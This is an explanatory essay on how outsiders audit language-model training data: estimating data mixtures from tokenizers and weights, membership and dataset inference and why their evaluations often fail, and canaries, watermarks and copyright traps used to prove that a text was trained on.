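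If the auditor can get token probabilities for chosen texts, the model doesn't have to write anything. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) compares how probable a target model and a small base model find texts from each domain. It gives more weight to domains that the target predicts better:

new share of domain *k* ∝ old share × e^(*d*ₖ/τ)

Here *d*ₖ is the target's average log-probability on the domain minus the base model's, and τ controls how strongly the shares respond. If code starts at 20%, *d* is 1 for code and 0 for everything else, and τ is 1, the new share of code is about 40%. Training the small model on the new mixture brought it closer to the target. However, the shares describe what the small model needs to catch up, not what the target's developer used.

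### What a tokenizer reveals

Many companies publish the tokenizers of their closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most of these tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single bytes (roughly, characters) and merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, often more than 100,000 times. After "t" and "h" have become "th", for example, a later step may merge "th" and "e" into "the".

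The order of the merges ranks the pairs by how common they were in the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break. That combination is rare in prose and very common in code, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

Hayase and colleagues turn the whole ranking into an estimate. Every merge produces a set of inequalities, because the pair that the tokenizer merged must have been at least as common as every other pair at that step:

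Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(merged pair) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ *c*ᵢ(any other pair)

Here αᵢ is the unknown share of category *i*, and *c*ᵢ is how often a pair occurs in sample text from that category after all the earlier merges.

Suppose the tokenizer's training sample contains only prose and code, and α is the share that is code. In every 1,000 bytes, pair A occurs 8 times in prose and twice in code, while pair B occurs twice in prose and 6 times in code. If the tokenizer merged A first, then 8(1 − α) + 2α ≥ 2(1 − α) + 6α, so code was at most 60% of the sample. Pair C occurs 4 times in prose and never in code. If the tokenizer merged B before C, and the first merge left these counts unchanged, code was at least 25%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Since the auditor's sample text never matches the developer's exactly, some inequalities will conflict, so the auditor chooses the shares that minimize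 the total violation.

Hayase and colleagues tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error in a share was about 0.01 percentage points for 112 languages, but about 1.3 points for five kinds of English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers), because these share most of their vocabulary. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia articles rather than general web text, which the tokenizers were trained on. Outsiders don't have the developer's own data, so the larger errors are a better guide to accuracy on commercial tokenizers.

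These errors are much smaller than LLMSurgeon's. In the results for commercial models, the sample used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code, 27% web text and 7% books, and only 3% was in languages other than English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the non-English share was 39%, and 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the sample. Both results fit OpenAI's statements that it trained the first model in the GPT-3.5 family on text and code, and that GPT-4o is more multilingual.

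Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and adding 27,744 of its own. The old merges are evidence about OpenAI's sample, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the new ones. They estimate that the data Meta used to learn the new merges was 48% non-English and 30% code.

### Why the tokenizer's data may not match the model's

Meta says that a little over 5% of Llama 3's pretraining data was in languages other than English, compared with 48% of the data behind the new merges. These figures are compatible because developers can give other languages extra weight when they build the tokenizer, whatever they later train the model on. This helps because a tokenizer built mostly on English splits Hindi or Thai into many small pieces, which makes those languages slower and more expensive to process.

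The first LLaMA model had a similar mismatch. Hayase and colleagues estimate that its tokenizer's sample was 23% books and 11% web text, but Meta reported training the model itself on 4.5% books and 82% web text. They suggest Meta built the tokenizer mainly on books because books use more standard vocabulary.

Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, and several open models, including OLMo and Pythia, have used the one made for GPT-NeoX. Models that share a tokenizer share its merge list, so the list can't show how their training data differed. A tokenizer is good evidence of which languages and formats its developer wanted to handle efficiently. An auditor shouldn't present the tokenizer's data mixture as the model's without some evidence that the developer trained both on the same data.

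### Tokens the model hardly saw

Under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, can reveal differences between the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data. If a phrase was common in the sample but almost absent from the training data, the model barely learns to use its token, which can cause odd behaviour. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes GPT-4 producing "jndl" or "jspb" when told to repeat that string. The string may come from the name of a Reddit user who had posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. If so, the forum was probably in the tokenizer's sample, but OpenAI used little or none of it to train GPT-4.

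An auditor who has a model's weights can search for such tokens systematically. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and training changes the embeddings of common tokens more than those of rare ones. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that measures based on embeddings correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the training data of an OLMo model. It also compares GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, both trained on the Pile. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI built on other data, and 200 of the 999 suspicious tokens tested were under-trained. GPT-NeoX uses a tokenizer built on the Pile, and only 10 of the 993 suspicious tokens tested were under-trained. A large number of under-trained tokens is therefore a sign that a developer borrowed its tokenizer or changed its training data after building the tokenizer.

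*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) summarises a report by the journalist Zeyi Yang, who found that many of the longest Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer were phrases from spam, gambling and pornographic websites. Tianle Cai, then a doctoral student at Princeton, took this as a sign that OpenAI had not cleaned its Chinese data properly. That is a fair conclusion about the data used to build the tokenizer, but OpenAI may have removed the spam before training the model.

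OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025 made further investigation possible. The model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", but it confirms that the models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. The models' embeddings are also public. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post from September 2025, used them to find unusual tokens and then tested those tokens on both gpt-oss and GPT-5, which has the same basic vocabulary.

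About 936 tokens, mostly reserved markers and stray bytes, had very small embeddings, probably because they never occurred in training. Many of the Chinese spam phrases had unusually large embeddings, which the post does not fully explain. Ordinary words such as "accordingly" had large embeddings too, and a commenter pointed out that many factors affect an embedding's size. Size alone therefore doesn't show whether a token was in the training data.

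The behavioural test is more convincing. The post's author took the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and asked each model four times to translate them and name the language. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer and served as a control, was always right. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the tokens and wrong all four times for 19. GPT-5 receives each phrase as a single token and can't see its characters, so it is unlikely to translate one reliably unless the phrase was in its training data. Failures are weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, for the same reasons as any other gap in a model's abilities.

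An auditor can tell from the successes that certain phrases were in the training data, but not how large a share of the data was spam or whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 on pornographic websites. The models did better on phrases that produced more search results on GitHub, with a correlation of 0.45. GitHub hosts some spam, but it also hosts lists of phrases for moderators to block. The phrases could have come from either, or from elsewhere on the web.

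### Working back from the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can also look for data that would explain the change. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a large public collection of text. They compute how training on each document would move the original weights, and search for a set of documents *B* whose combined effect points towards the final weights:

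maximise Σ **u**(*x*) · (θ_final − θ_original), over the documents *x* in *B*

Here **u**(*x*) is the change that document *x* would cause, and the dot product is large when this change points in the same direction as the real one. The method adds documents one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. This matters because taking the documents with the highest individual scores produced many near-duplicates and did worse than choosing at random.

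In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to sort news stories into four subjects. They then used their method to choose 1,000 Wikipedia passages, labelled them with the fine-tuned model, and trained a new model on them. The new model classified 80% of stories correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. With Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on ordinary documents, training on the chosen texts again produced a better model than training on random ones.

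However, the chosen texts were not much more like the real data. In the news test, the share of vocabulary in common rose only from 82% to 85%. In the Llama tests, measures of similarity barely changed. The method finds text that has much the same effect as the training data, and quite different texts can have that effect. A news classifier trained on Wikipedia passages did almost as well as one trained on passages from the news collection (79% against 82%), so an auditor who tried both collections could not confidently say which one the developer had used. The results improved when the public collection contained some of the real training data, so the method may help narrow a search for a published dataset.

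The method that Morris and colleagues tested can't estimate a pretraining mixture, because it needs the model's starting weights, and developers rarely publish the random weights that pretraining starts from. It suits models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose developer has released both the base model and the reasoning model but not the data used to turn one into the other. Morris and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning sets of only 10,000 short examples, far less than the post-training data of a current commercial model.

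## Testing whether a particular text or dataset was used

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on their book can investigate with membership inference, which is more useful here than an estimate that books made up 5% of the corpus. The auditor measures how well the model predicts a passage from the book and compares this with how well it would have predicted the passage without training on it. The measurement is easy if the service returns token probabilities, but the comparison is much harder.

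### From a score to a verdict

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the idea in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). They targeted classifiers, such as programs that label photographs, which tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. To measure this difference, they trained up to 100 imitations of a target, called shadow models, on data they had chosen. Because they knew which examples each shadow model had seen, they could train a separate program to recognise training examples from a model's outputs, and then use it on the real target.

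For a language model, the usual signal is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at each token of the passage:

L(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

A model's loss on a passage is lower when it gives the passage's tokens higher probabilities. The loss is 3.0 if every token gets a probability of 5%, and 0.69 if every token gets 50%. Training on a passage lowers its loss, so the simplest test flags any passage whose loss is below a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold using passages known to be outside the training data, so the false positive rate holds only for passages of that kind.

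Some passages have a low loss simply because they are predictable. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the plain loss with four scores that try to correct for this:

- The reference score subtracts the loss of a second model that did not train on the passage. Suppose a list of the months has a loss of 0.4 in both models, while a private letter has a loss of 2.9 in the target and 3.4 in the reference model. Only the letter looks like a member.
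- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text the most.
- The neighbourhood score compares the loss with the average loss of slightly altered copies. A model that has seen the original should predict it better than the copies.
- The Min-K% score averages only over the K% of tokens that the model found least probable.

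Min-K% assumes that an unfamiliar passage nearly always contains a few words, such as a surname, to which the model assigns low probability, and that training on the passage raises those probabilities. In a ten-token passage with K set to 20, only the two least probable tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the score is 6.6. If they are 1% and 2%, the score is 4.3. A lower score is a sign that the passage was in the training data.

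### Why the early successes did not last

Weijia Shi and colleagues, who proposed Min-K% in 2023, could not see the training data of the models they tested, so they treated Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. On this dataset, WikiMIA, their score had an AUC of 0.74 for LLaMA-30B. On BookMIA, a similar dataset of books, it reached 0.88 for GPT-3. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) counts at least ten later tests that other researchers evaluated in much the same way.

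Duan and colleagues used a cleaner design, testing the Pythia models. The developers trained these models on the Pile but held out a random part, so members and non-members differ only by chance. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC for the whole Pile was 0.51 for the plain loss, 0.52 for Min-K% and 0.56 for the reference score. Code from GitHub was the only kind of text on which any score's AUC exceeded 0.6.

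Duan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train large models on so much text, most of it used about once, that a single passage has little effect on the model. The tests worked better on models that had been trained on the same data several times. The second is that "unseen" text is rarely all new. In the average Wikipedia article from the held-out part of the Pile, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data.

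Neither explanation accounts for the high scores on WikiMIA, where Min-K% was detecting the age of the articles. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia articles from the held-out part of the Pile, so that the Pythia models had trained on neither group. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) went further in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by not using the models at all. For eight published datasets, they built simple classifiers that use only the candidate text or caption, and all of them beat the best published test. The table shows six of the eight.

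| Dataset | Measure | Best published test | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.4% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.88 | 0.905 |
| Scientific papers, with non-members from the month after the cutoff | Members caught at 1% | 5.9% | 13.4% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% | 18.8% | 59.6% |
| Multi-Webdata (captioned images) | Members caught at 1% | 40.3% | 83.5% |
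| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 9.9% |

The classifiers were crude. The one for WikiMIA extracted the dates mentioned in an article and checked whether the latest was before 2023, which caught 52.3% of members. For the scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. LAION-MI was carefully built to match members and non-members, using foreign captions translated into English as the non-members. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as non-breaking spaces, so any caption that contained one was almost certainly a member.

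Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts to find which words distinguished the two groups. In WikiMIA the most useful words were years, and the AUC was 0.99. In BookMIA they were fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were handled differently in the two groups of books. One of the flawed datasets was their own set of Project Gutenberg books. They had matched the books by original publication date, but the site had changed its standard opening and closing text over the years. After they cut the first and last tenth of each book, the word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89, partly because books added to the site more recently contained fewer racial slurs.

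Attempts to clean the data can also create a difference between members and non-members. Duan and colleagues removed the Pile's non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, so that the rest would be more clearly new. The remaining texts were unusual, and word counts alone separated them from members with an AUC of 0.78 for medical papers and 0.86 for code. Word counts had done no better than guessing on the random split before this cleaning. An auditor should run this kind of check before any membership test. If a classifier that has never queried the model can tell the suspect texts from the comparison texts, the membership test's error rates mean very little.

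### The strongest test on language models

Near-chance results might only mean that researchers had used weak tests. The strongest known method, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, returns to Shokri's idea of training imitations. For each candidate passage, the auditor trains many reference models, half with the passage in their data and half without, and records its loss in each. This gives two spreads of losses, and the auditor computes

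Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(*s*) / *p*_out(*s*)

Here *s* is the passage's loss in the target model, *p*_in is how common that loss is among the reference models trained on the passage, and *p*_out is how common it is among those not trained on it. If a loss of 2.9 is three times as common in the first group as in the second, the likelihood ratio is 3.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test how well these attacks work. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and most tests used 128 reference models. When the target model was trained once on each text, with the standard amount of data for its size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70, with no steady trend as models grew. Repetition made membership easier to detect. A model trained twice on half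 the data gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for one trained once on all of it.

Nobody outside the developer could run this test on a leading commercial model, since each reference model would cost about as much to train as the original. Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what cheaper tests could achieve.

They also tested whether verdicts on individual texts were stable, using 127 target models trained on the same data in different random orders. The AUC hardly varied (0.752 ± 0.007), but the individual verdicts did. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18% of members were split so evenly across the models that they were consistent with coin flips. This almost never happened with non-members, so the instability mainly causes misses. A positive result from this test is still some evidence that a text was used, but a negative result is very weak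 evidence that the developer left it out.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports similar instability in image classifiers. Across 12 runs that differed only in random seed, the set of images the test flagged in every run shrank sharply as the number of runs grew.

### What 2026 added

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on the open model OLMo 2. Training on a document left a measurable effect, but tests that use only the model's token probabilities mostly failed to detect it when the texts left out of training were equally hard to predict. Works that appeared four to eight times in the data could be tested. For most texts seen once, the error rate was too high to support an accusation, though short StackExchange posts were a partial exception. After the official post-training, 89% of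 the effect remained, so developers of commercial products cannot assume that turning a base model into an assistant has erased the evidence.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard tests confuse training on one exact record with training on very similar ones, so a positive result may come from a different version of the text. Word-for-word completion of a passage is ambiguous in the same way. Tests can also miss training on a similar version. Duan and colleagues found that when they changed a tiny fraction of the words in a text the model had been trained on, the tests confidently classified it as a non-member. An author who tests the published edition of a book could therefore fail to detect that a developer trained on the proofs.

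Membership is easier to detect in some image generators. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly feed a model's output back in as its next input. Images from the training set change slowly, while unseen images drift towards other images that the model trained on. For the image generator VAR-d30, adding measurements of this drift to the best existing test raised the share of members detected from 92.0% to 92.5% at a 1% false positive rate, which is a likelihood ratio of about 92 for a single image. For VAR-d24, a smaller relative, the share rose from 22.8% to only 25.2%. In a separate experiment with small models that went through their images 400 times, membership became harder to detect as the training set grew, so the best results probably apply to models trained on each image many times.

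The gains that Łapacz and Pawlak report for language models are less convincing. On a Pythia model, the average share of members caught by the best existing test rose from 18.4% to 24.3%. However, they used the heavily cleaned version of the Pile data, in which Meeus and colleagues could partly tell members from non-members by counting words. Some of the improvement may come from measuring that difference between the two groups more thoroughly.

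A result for music has a similar weakness. In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a test that needs only black-box access. They write a caption for a track, prompt the model with it, and use a classifier to compare the output with the original track. The classifier reached 98.6% accuracy on Stable Audio Open, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. But the members (tracks from the training data) were real recordings, while the non-members were generated by another AI system from the same captions. Because the classifier receives the track as well as the model's output, it could score well by distinguishing real recordings from synthetic audio. The best-performing version represented sound by its fine acoustic detail, where one would expect to find traces of a generator.

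Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the signal may depend on how they made the non-members, but they report no check with a classifier that doesn't use the model. They also cite an earlier study, *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025), which used the ordinary training and test splits of public datasets. In that study, tests of single tracks did little better than chance on AudioLDM2, one of the models on which Liu and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy.

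### Pooling many texts

A signal too weak to show whether a single text was used in training may be clear when averaged over many texts. Suppose that training on a text lowers its score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for single texts is then 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the auditor averages the scores of 1,000 suspect texts and 1,000 comparison texts, the expected difference between the averages is 2.2 times its standard error, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. With 5,000 texts in each group, the expected difference is five times its standard error, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

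Dataset inference uses this arithmetic. Maini and colleagues describe a procedure for a data owner, such as an author, and a neutral arbiter who can obtain token probabilities from the developer.

1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter splits each set into halves, A and B.
2. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for every text in half A.
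3. A linear formula learns which weighting of those scores best separates the suspect texts from the unpublished ones. This step matters because no single score works everywhere. One group of scores had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts.
4. The arbiter applies the weighting to half B and uses a *t*-test to compare the averages of the two sets.

The result is a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the developer had not used the suspect texts. Maini and colleagues tried the procedure on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 texts from each. The *p*-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for all 20 parts, and below 0.001 for nearly all. When they compared two sets of held-out texts, which should show no difference, the *p*-value was never below 0.58. For more than half of the parts, about 100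 texts were enough to get below the threshold.

The high *p*-values for unused text partly result from the method. Maini and colleagues repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the results as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₀), so ten unremarkable values of 0.5 combine to 0.999. The formula is strict, which protects developers, but 20 comparisons without a false alarm are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because by themselves they are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

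Pooling also makes any other difference between the two sets easier to detect. If the suspect texts score a tenth of a standard deviation lower because they are better edited, the *t*-test gives the same tiny *p*-value as if the developer had trained on them. Single-text tests on WikiMIA had failed because of such differences, and a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. The procedure therefore depends on the unpublished texts being comparable to the suspect ones, which Maini and colleagues call its central limitation.

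### The missing null hypothesis

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better tests will not solve the problem. To know a test's false positive rate for a given text, one has to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left that text out of the corpus and otherwise trained it the same way. An outsider can't produce that model because the corpus is secret, the training procedure is often secret too, and even one training run would be too expensive.

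In practice, auditors estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other texts that the developer could not have used. The rate for those texts can differ from the rate for the text in question. Suppose that half of all models that never saw a certain poem would predict it well by luck, and that none of them would predict any other unseen poem well. The false positive rate for that poem is 50%, but an auditor who runs the test on a thousand other unseen poems will find a rate of zero.

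Zhang and colleagues describe one case in which the rate can be known without retraining. Before publication, the owner draws the text at random from *N* equally likely versions. Later, the auditor ranks all the versions by their loss in the model. If the developer did not train on the published version, it is no more likely than any other to be near the top, so

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

for a test that requires it to be among the first *k*. With 1,000 versions and a place in the first ten, the rate is at most 1%. The rule holds only if the choice was random and nothing else in the training data depends on it.

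Using drafts for dataset inference violates both conditions. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may predict it better without having seen either. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. In their example, a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its corpus and trains only on openly licensed text such as Wikipedia. The model will still predict the published book better than a copy that uses "Leo Osborne" instead, because so many articles, reviews and fan pages mention Harry Potter. Comparing the two versions would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer trained on the books.

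Meeus and colleagues proposed in earlier work choosing texts from just before and just after the training cutoff, which avoids most of the change in style. Zhang and colleagues object that this can only settle whether texts from those few weeks were used. The developer may also have copied the source a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspect texts would be in the training data, even if hundreds of older ones were. The official cutoff isn't a reliable boundary either, as OpenAI acknowledges.

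### How far the objections reach

The argument means that no error rate can be guaranteed for ordinary published text, but the tests may still be informative. If a procedure rarely gives false alarms on several open models, an auditor has a reason to expect the same of a closed one, though the developer can fairly reply that its model is different. The effect of publication also varies, from overwhelming for Harry Potter to probably slight for a maintenance manual that few people quote.

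Maini and colleagues argue that requiring unpublished text is realistic because writers and artists commonly keep rejected versions. For owners who have none, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, 2025) train a generator to write comparison texts in the style of the suspect ones, then correct for the difference between human and machine writing. More people can then use the procedure, but its result depends on the correction being accurate. The music study shows how easily a classifier can detect synthetic comparisons.

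Work on cleaner evaluation has mostly sought better comparisons. Meeus and colleagues recommend that developers set aside a random part of their data before training, as the Pile's creators did. This takes little effort and would give an arbiter the comparison group that outsiders lack, but it requires the developer's cooperation. They also suggest inserting random strings into texts before release, which creates the known odds used in Zhang and colleagues' ranking rule. For texts already published, they propose regression discontinuity, a method from economics that tests for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff date instead of comparing all earlier texts with all later ones.

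Other researchers have tried to limit the share of flagged texts that are mistakes. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add this limit to existing tests, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) provides one for a set of texts. If the limit is 5% and the test flags 200 texts, the auditor should expect no more than about ten to be mistakes. This is more useful to a publisher with a large archive than a false positive rate for each text. The auditor still needs comparable non-members to know how unused texts score.

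*What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that someone can also deliberately plant text on the web to make a test falsely indicate that a developer used a particular work. The planted text doesn't have to resemble the work closely, so this can happen even if the developer removes the work and all its near-copies from the training data. A positive result is more reliable when the work's owner had no opportunity, or no motive, to plant such text.

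### The O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

In the best-known use of these methods on a commercial model, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested whether OpenAI had trained on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming books. Most of the books' text is behind a paywall. Tim O'Reilly, who co-wrote the paper, founded the company, so the team had lawful access to the text and an interest in the result.

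Rosenblat and colleagues used a test called DE-COP, which needs only the model's answers. The auditor shows the model four versions of a paragraph, one the original and the others paraphrases written by another AI system, and asks which is the exact text. Someone who had never seen the book would be right about a quarter of the time, unless the paraphrases were recognizable as such. The researchers ran the test on almost 14,000 paragraphs and compared the results for books published before the model's training cutoff, which OpenAI could have used, with those for books published after it.

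For paywalled text, GPT-4o's results separated the earlier books from the later ones with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC was 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, and about 0.5 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same training cutoff as GPT-4o.

The comparison is again between older and newer texts, and Meeus and colleagues list DE-COP among the tests whose original evaluation had this flaw. A book published after the cutoff may describe software that the model hardly knows, which could make the original paragraph harder to pick out even if OpenAI used none of the books. Rosenblat and colleagues included GPT-4o mini as a control, reasoning that a change in language over time should affect both models. This is sensible, but the control is weak because a smaller model remembers less and is also worse at spotting subtle clues. It could score 0.5 whether GPT-4o's result came from training on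 the books or from differences between older and newer texts. A model as capable as GPT-4o that was known not to have trained on the books would be a much better control.

The results for free previews are also puzzling, because GPT-4o's AUC on those parts of the books was only 0.64. If OpenAI had obtained complete copies, for instance from the pirate library LibGen, which held all the books tested, the copies would have included the previews, and GPT-4o should have recognised them about as well as the rest. The difference may be noise. With 34 books divided evenly between the two groups, an AUC of 0.82 would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and an uneven division would widen it.

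Rosenblat and colleagues accept that the text could have reached OpenAI by another route, such as customers pasting paragraphs into ChatGPT. The finding makes it more likely that GPT-4o trained on some paywalled O'Reilly text. It is much weaker evidence about how OpenAI got that text, or about whether GPT-4o trained on any particular one of the 34 books.

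## Proving use with extracted text and planted marks

The O'Reilly result would be easier to interpret if the publisher had put a randomly chosen string of characters in each book before releasing it. Except by chance, a model won't assign that string a higher probability than other random strings unless it was trained on it. Owners who didn't plant a string may still be able to get a model to output long passages of their text. In both cases the auditor can show that a false alarm is very unlikely, which ordinary membership tests can't do because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without the text.

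### Canaries and the rank test

A canary is a random string that an owner places in a text before publication to test later whether a developer trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. Their ranking rule applies directly to these identifiers. The publisher could draw an article's identifier from a list of 1,000, keep the other 999 private, and later check whether a new model has a lower loss on the real one than on any of the others.

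If the developer did not train on the article, the model contains no information about which identifier the publisher drew. It may still predict some identifiers better than others, perhaps because they contain repeated digits. But only one of the 1,000 can rank first, and the publisher was equally likely to draw any of them, so the chance that it drew the top-ranked one is 1 in 1,000. The general bound of *k*/*N* follows in the same way, because at most *k* of the *N* possible strings can rank in the top *k*.

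If a model that had trained on the canary would rank it first half the time, a first place gives a likelihood ratio of 500 (50% divided by 0.1%). If the odds of use were 1 to 100 before the test, they rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. These figures apply to a single planned test. A publisher that tests 200 different canaries separately has an 18% chance of at least one ranking first by luck.

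The owner has to choose the identifier at random before the developer collects the data, and keep the unused identifiers out of the training data. If the full list leaks onto the web, the model may learn the unused identifiers too, and the chosen one will no longer stand out.

A canary also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because Zhang and colleagues suggest putting it in a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display, where few people will ever notice or discuss it. The owner would probably also have to prove that the draw was random and took place before publication, for example by depositing the list with a third party beforehand.

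The main drawback is that the method works only for text the owner marked in advance, so a novelist whose book came out unmarked in 2015 can't use it. The auditor also needs the probabilities the model gives to chosen strings, which many commercial services don't provide.

### How often a mark must appear

A model learns little from a random string that it sees once, so owners have to repeat their marks. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tests two ways of doing this. One adds the same random string to many documents. The other replaces some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, which makes the tokenizer split words into unusual pieces. The owner randomly chooses which letters to replace, so an auditor can compare the published pattern with others that were equally likely.

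In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents did little to improve detection. Longer strings kept improving it, because an average over more tokens is less noisy. A mark of fixed size became harder to detect as the training data grew and easier as the model grew. Lookalike letters worked less well when several owners used them, whereas random strings did not interfere with one another.

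Wei and colleagues tested a large model, BLOOM-176B, using hashes that were already in its training data. Hashes are random-looking codes that software computes from files. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times were reliably detectable at a false positive rate of 5%. Some 128-character hashes were extremely clear after 12 occurrences, while 32-character ones needed more than 100. Copies within a single document seemed to help detection less than copies spread across many. BLOOM trained on about 366 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 on about 16 times as many, so 90 is only a rough guide for current models.

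Copyright traps are a similar idea, borrowed from mapmakers who drew fictitious streets to catch copyists. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, used another language model to write trap passages and inserted each into a different public-domain book. They helped train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, including the books. Existing membership tests could barely detect the unmarked books, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing the traps from similar passages the researchers had left out, in most cases using the best of three tests.

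| Length of trap | 10 copies in the book | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Even the best of these results is weak for a single book. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.748 means that a trap's score would pass a threshold with a 1% false positive rate only about 8% of the time. If an owner had 20 books, each with its own trap, the average of their scores would pass about 97% of the time at the same false positive rate. Strange passages made better traps than predictable ones, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with 0.65.

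Marks were much easier to detect in BLOOM, which has over 100 times as many parameters as this model and trained on about an eighth as much data. That fits the effects of scale that Wei and colleagues found.

Many developers remove duplicates from their data before training. Deleting duplicate documents doesn't affect a mark, because the articles that contain it differ as a whole. Deleting repeated passages would remove most copies of a random string or trap. Meeus and colleagues expect traps to remain useful because deleting repeated passages is expensive and can make a model worse at some tasks. They also checked that a web crawler used to build Common Crawl would collect a trap hidden in a page's code. However, a developer who knows what to look for can remove hidden text or change lookalike letters back.

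Marks that read like normal prose are harder to filter out. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes adding invented facts. The auditor can test whether the finished model learned them by asking it a plain question, without token probabilities. If the owner draws the invented answer at random from a list of 20, a model that never saw it has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it from the list. However, people may believe the invented fact and repeat it, so it could reach the developer from another website.

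*LexiMark* (2025) describes replacing the least predictable words in a text with even less predictable synonyms, which made the text easier for membership tests to detect. This strengthens the signal but doesn't give a known false positive rate unless the owner also chooses among synonyms at random.

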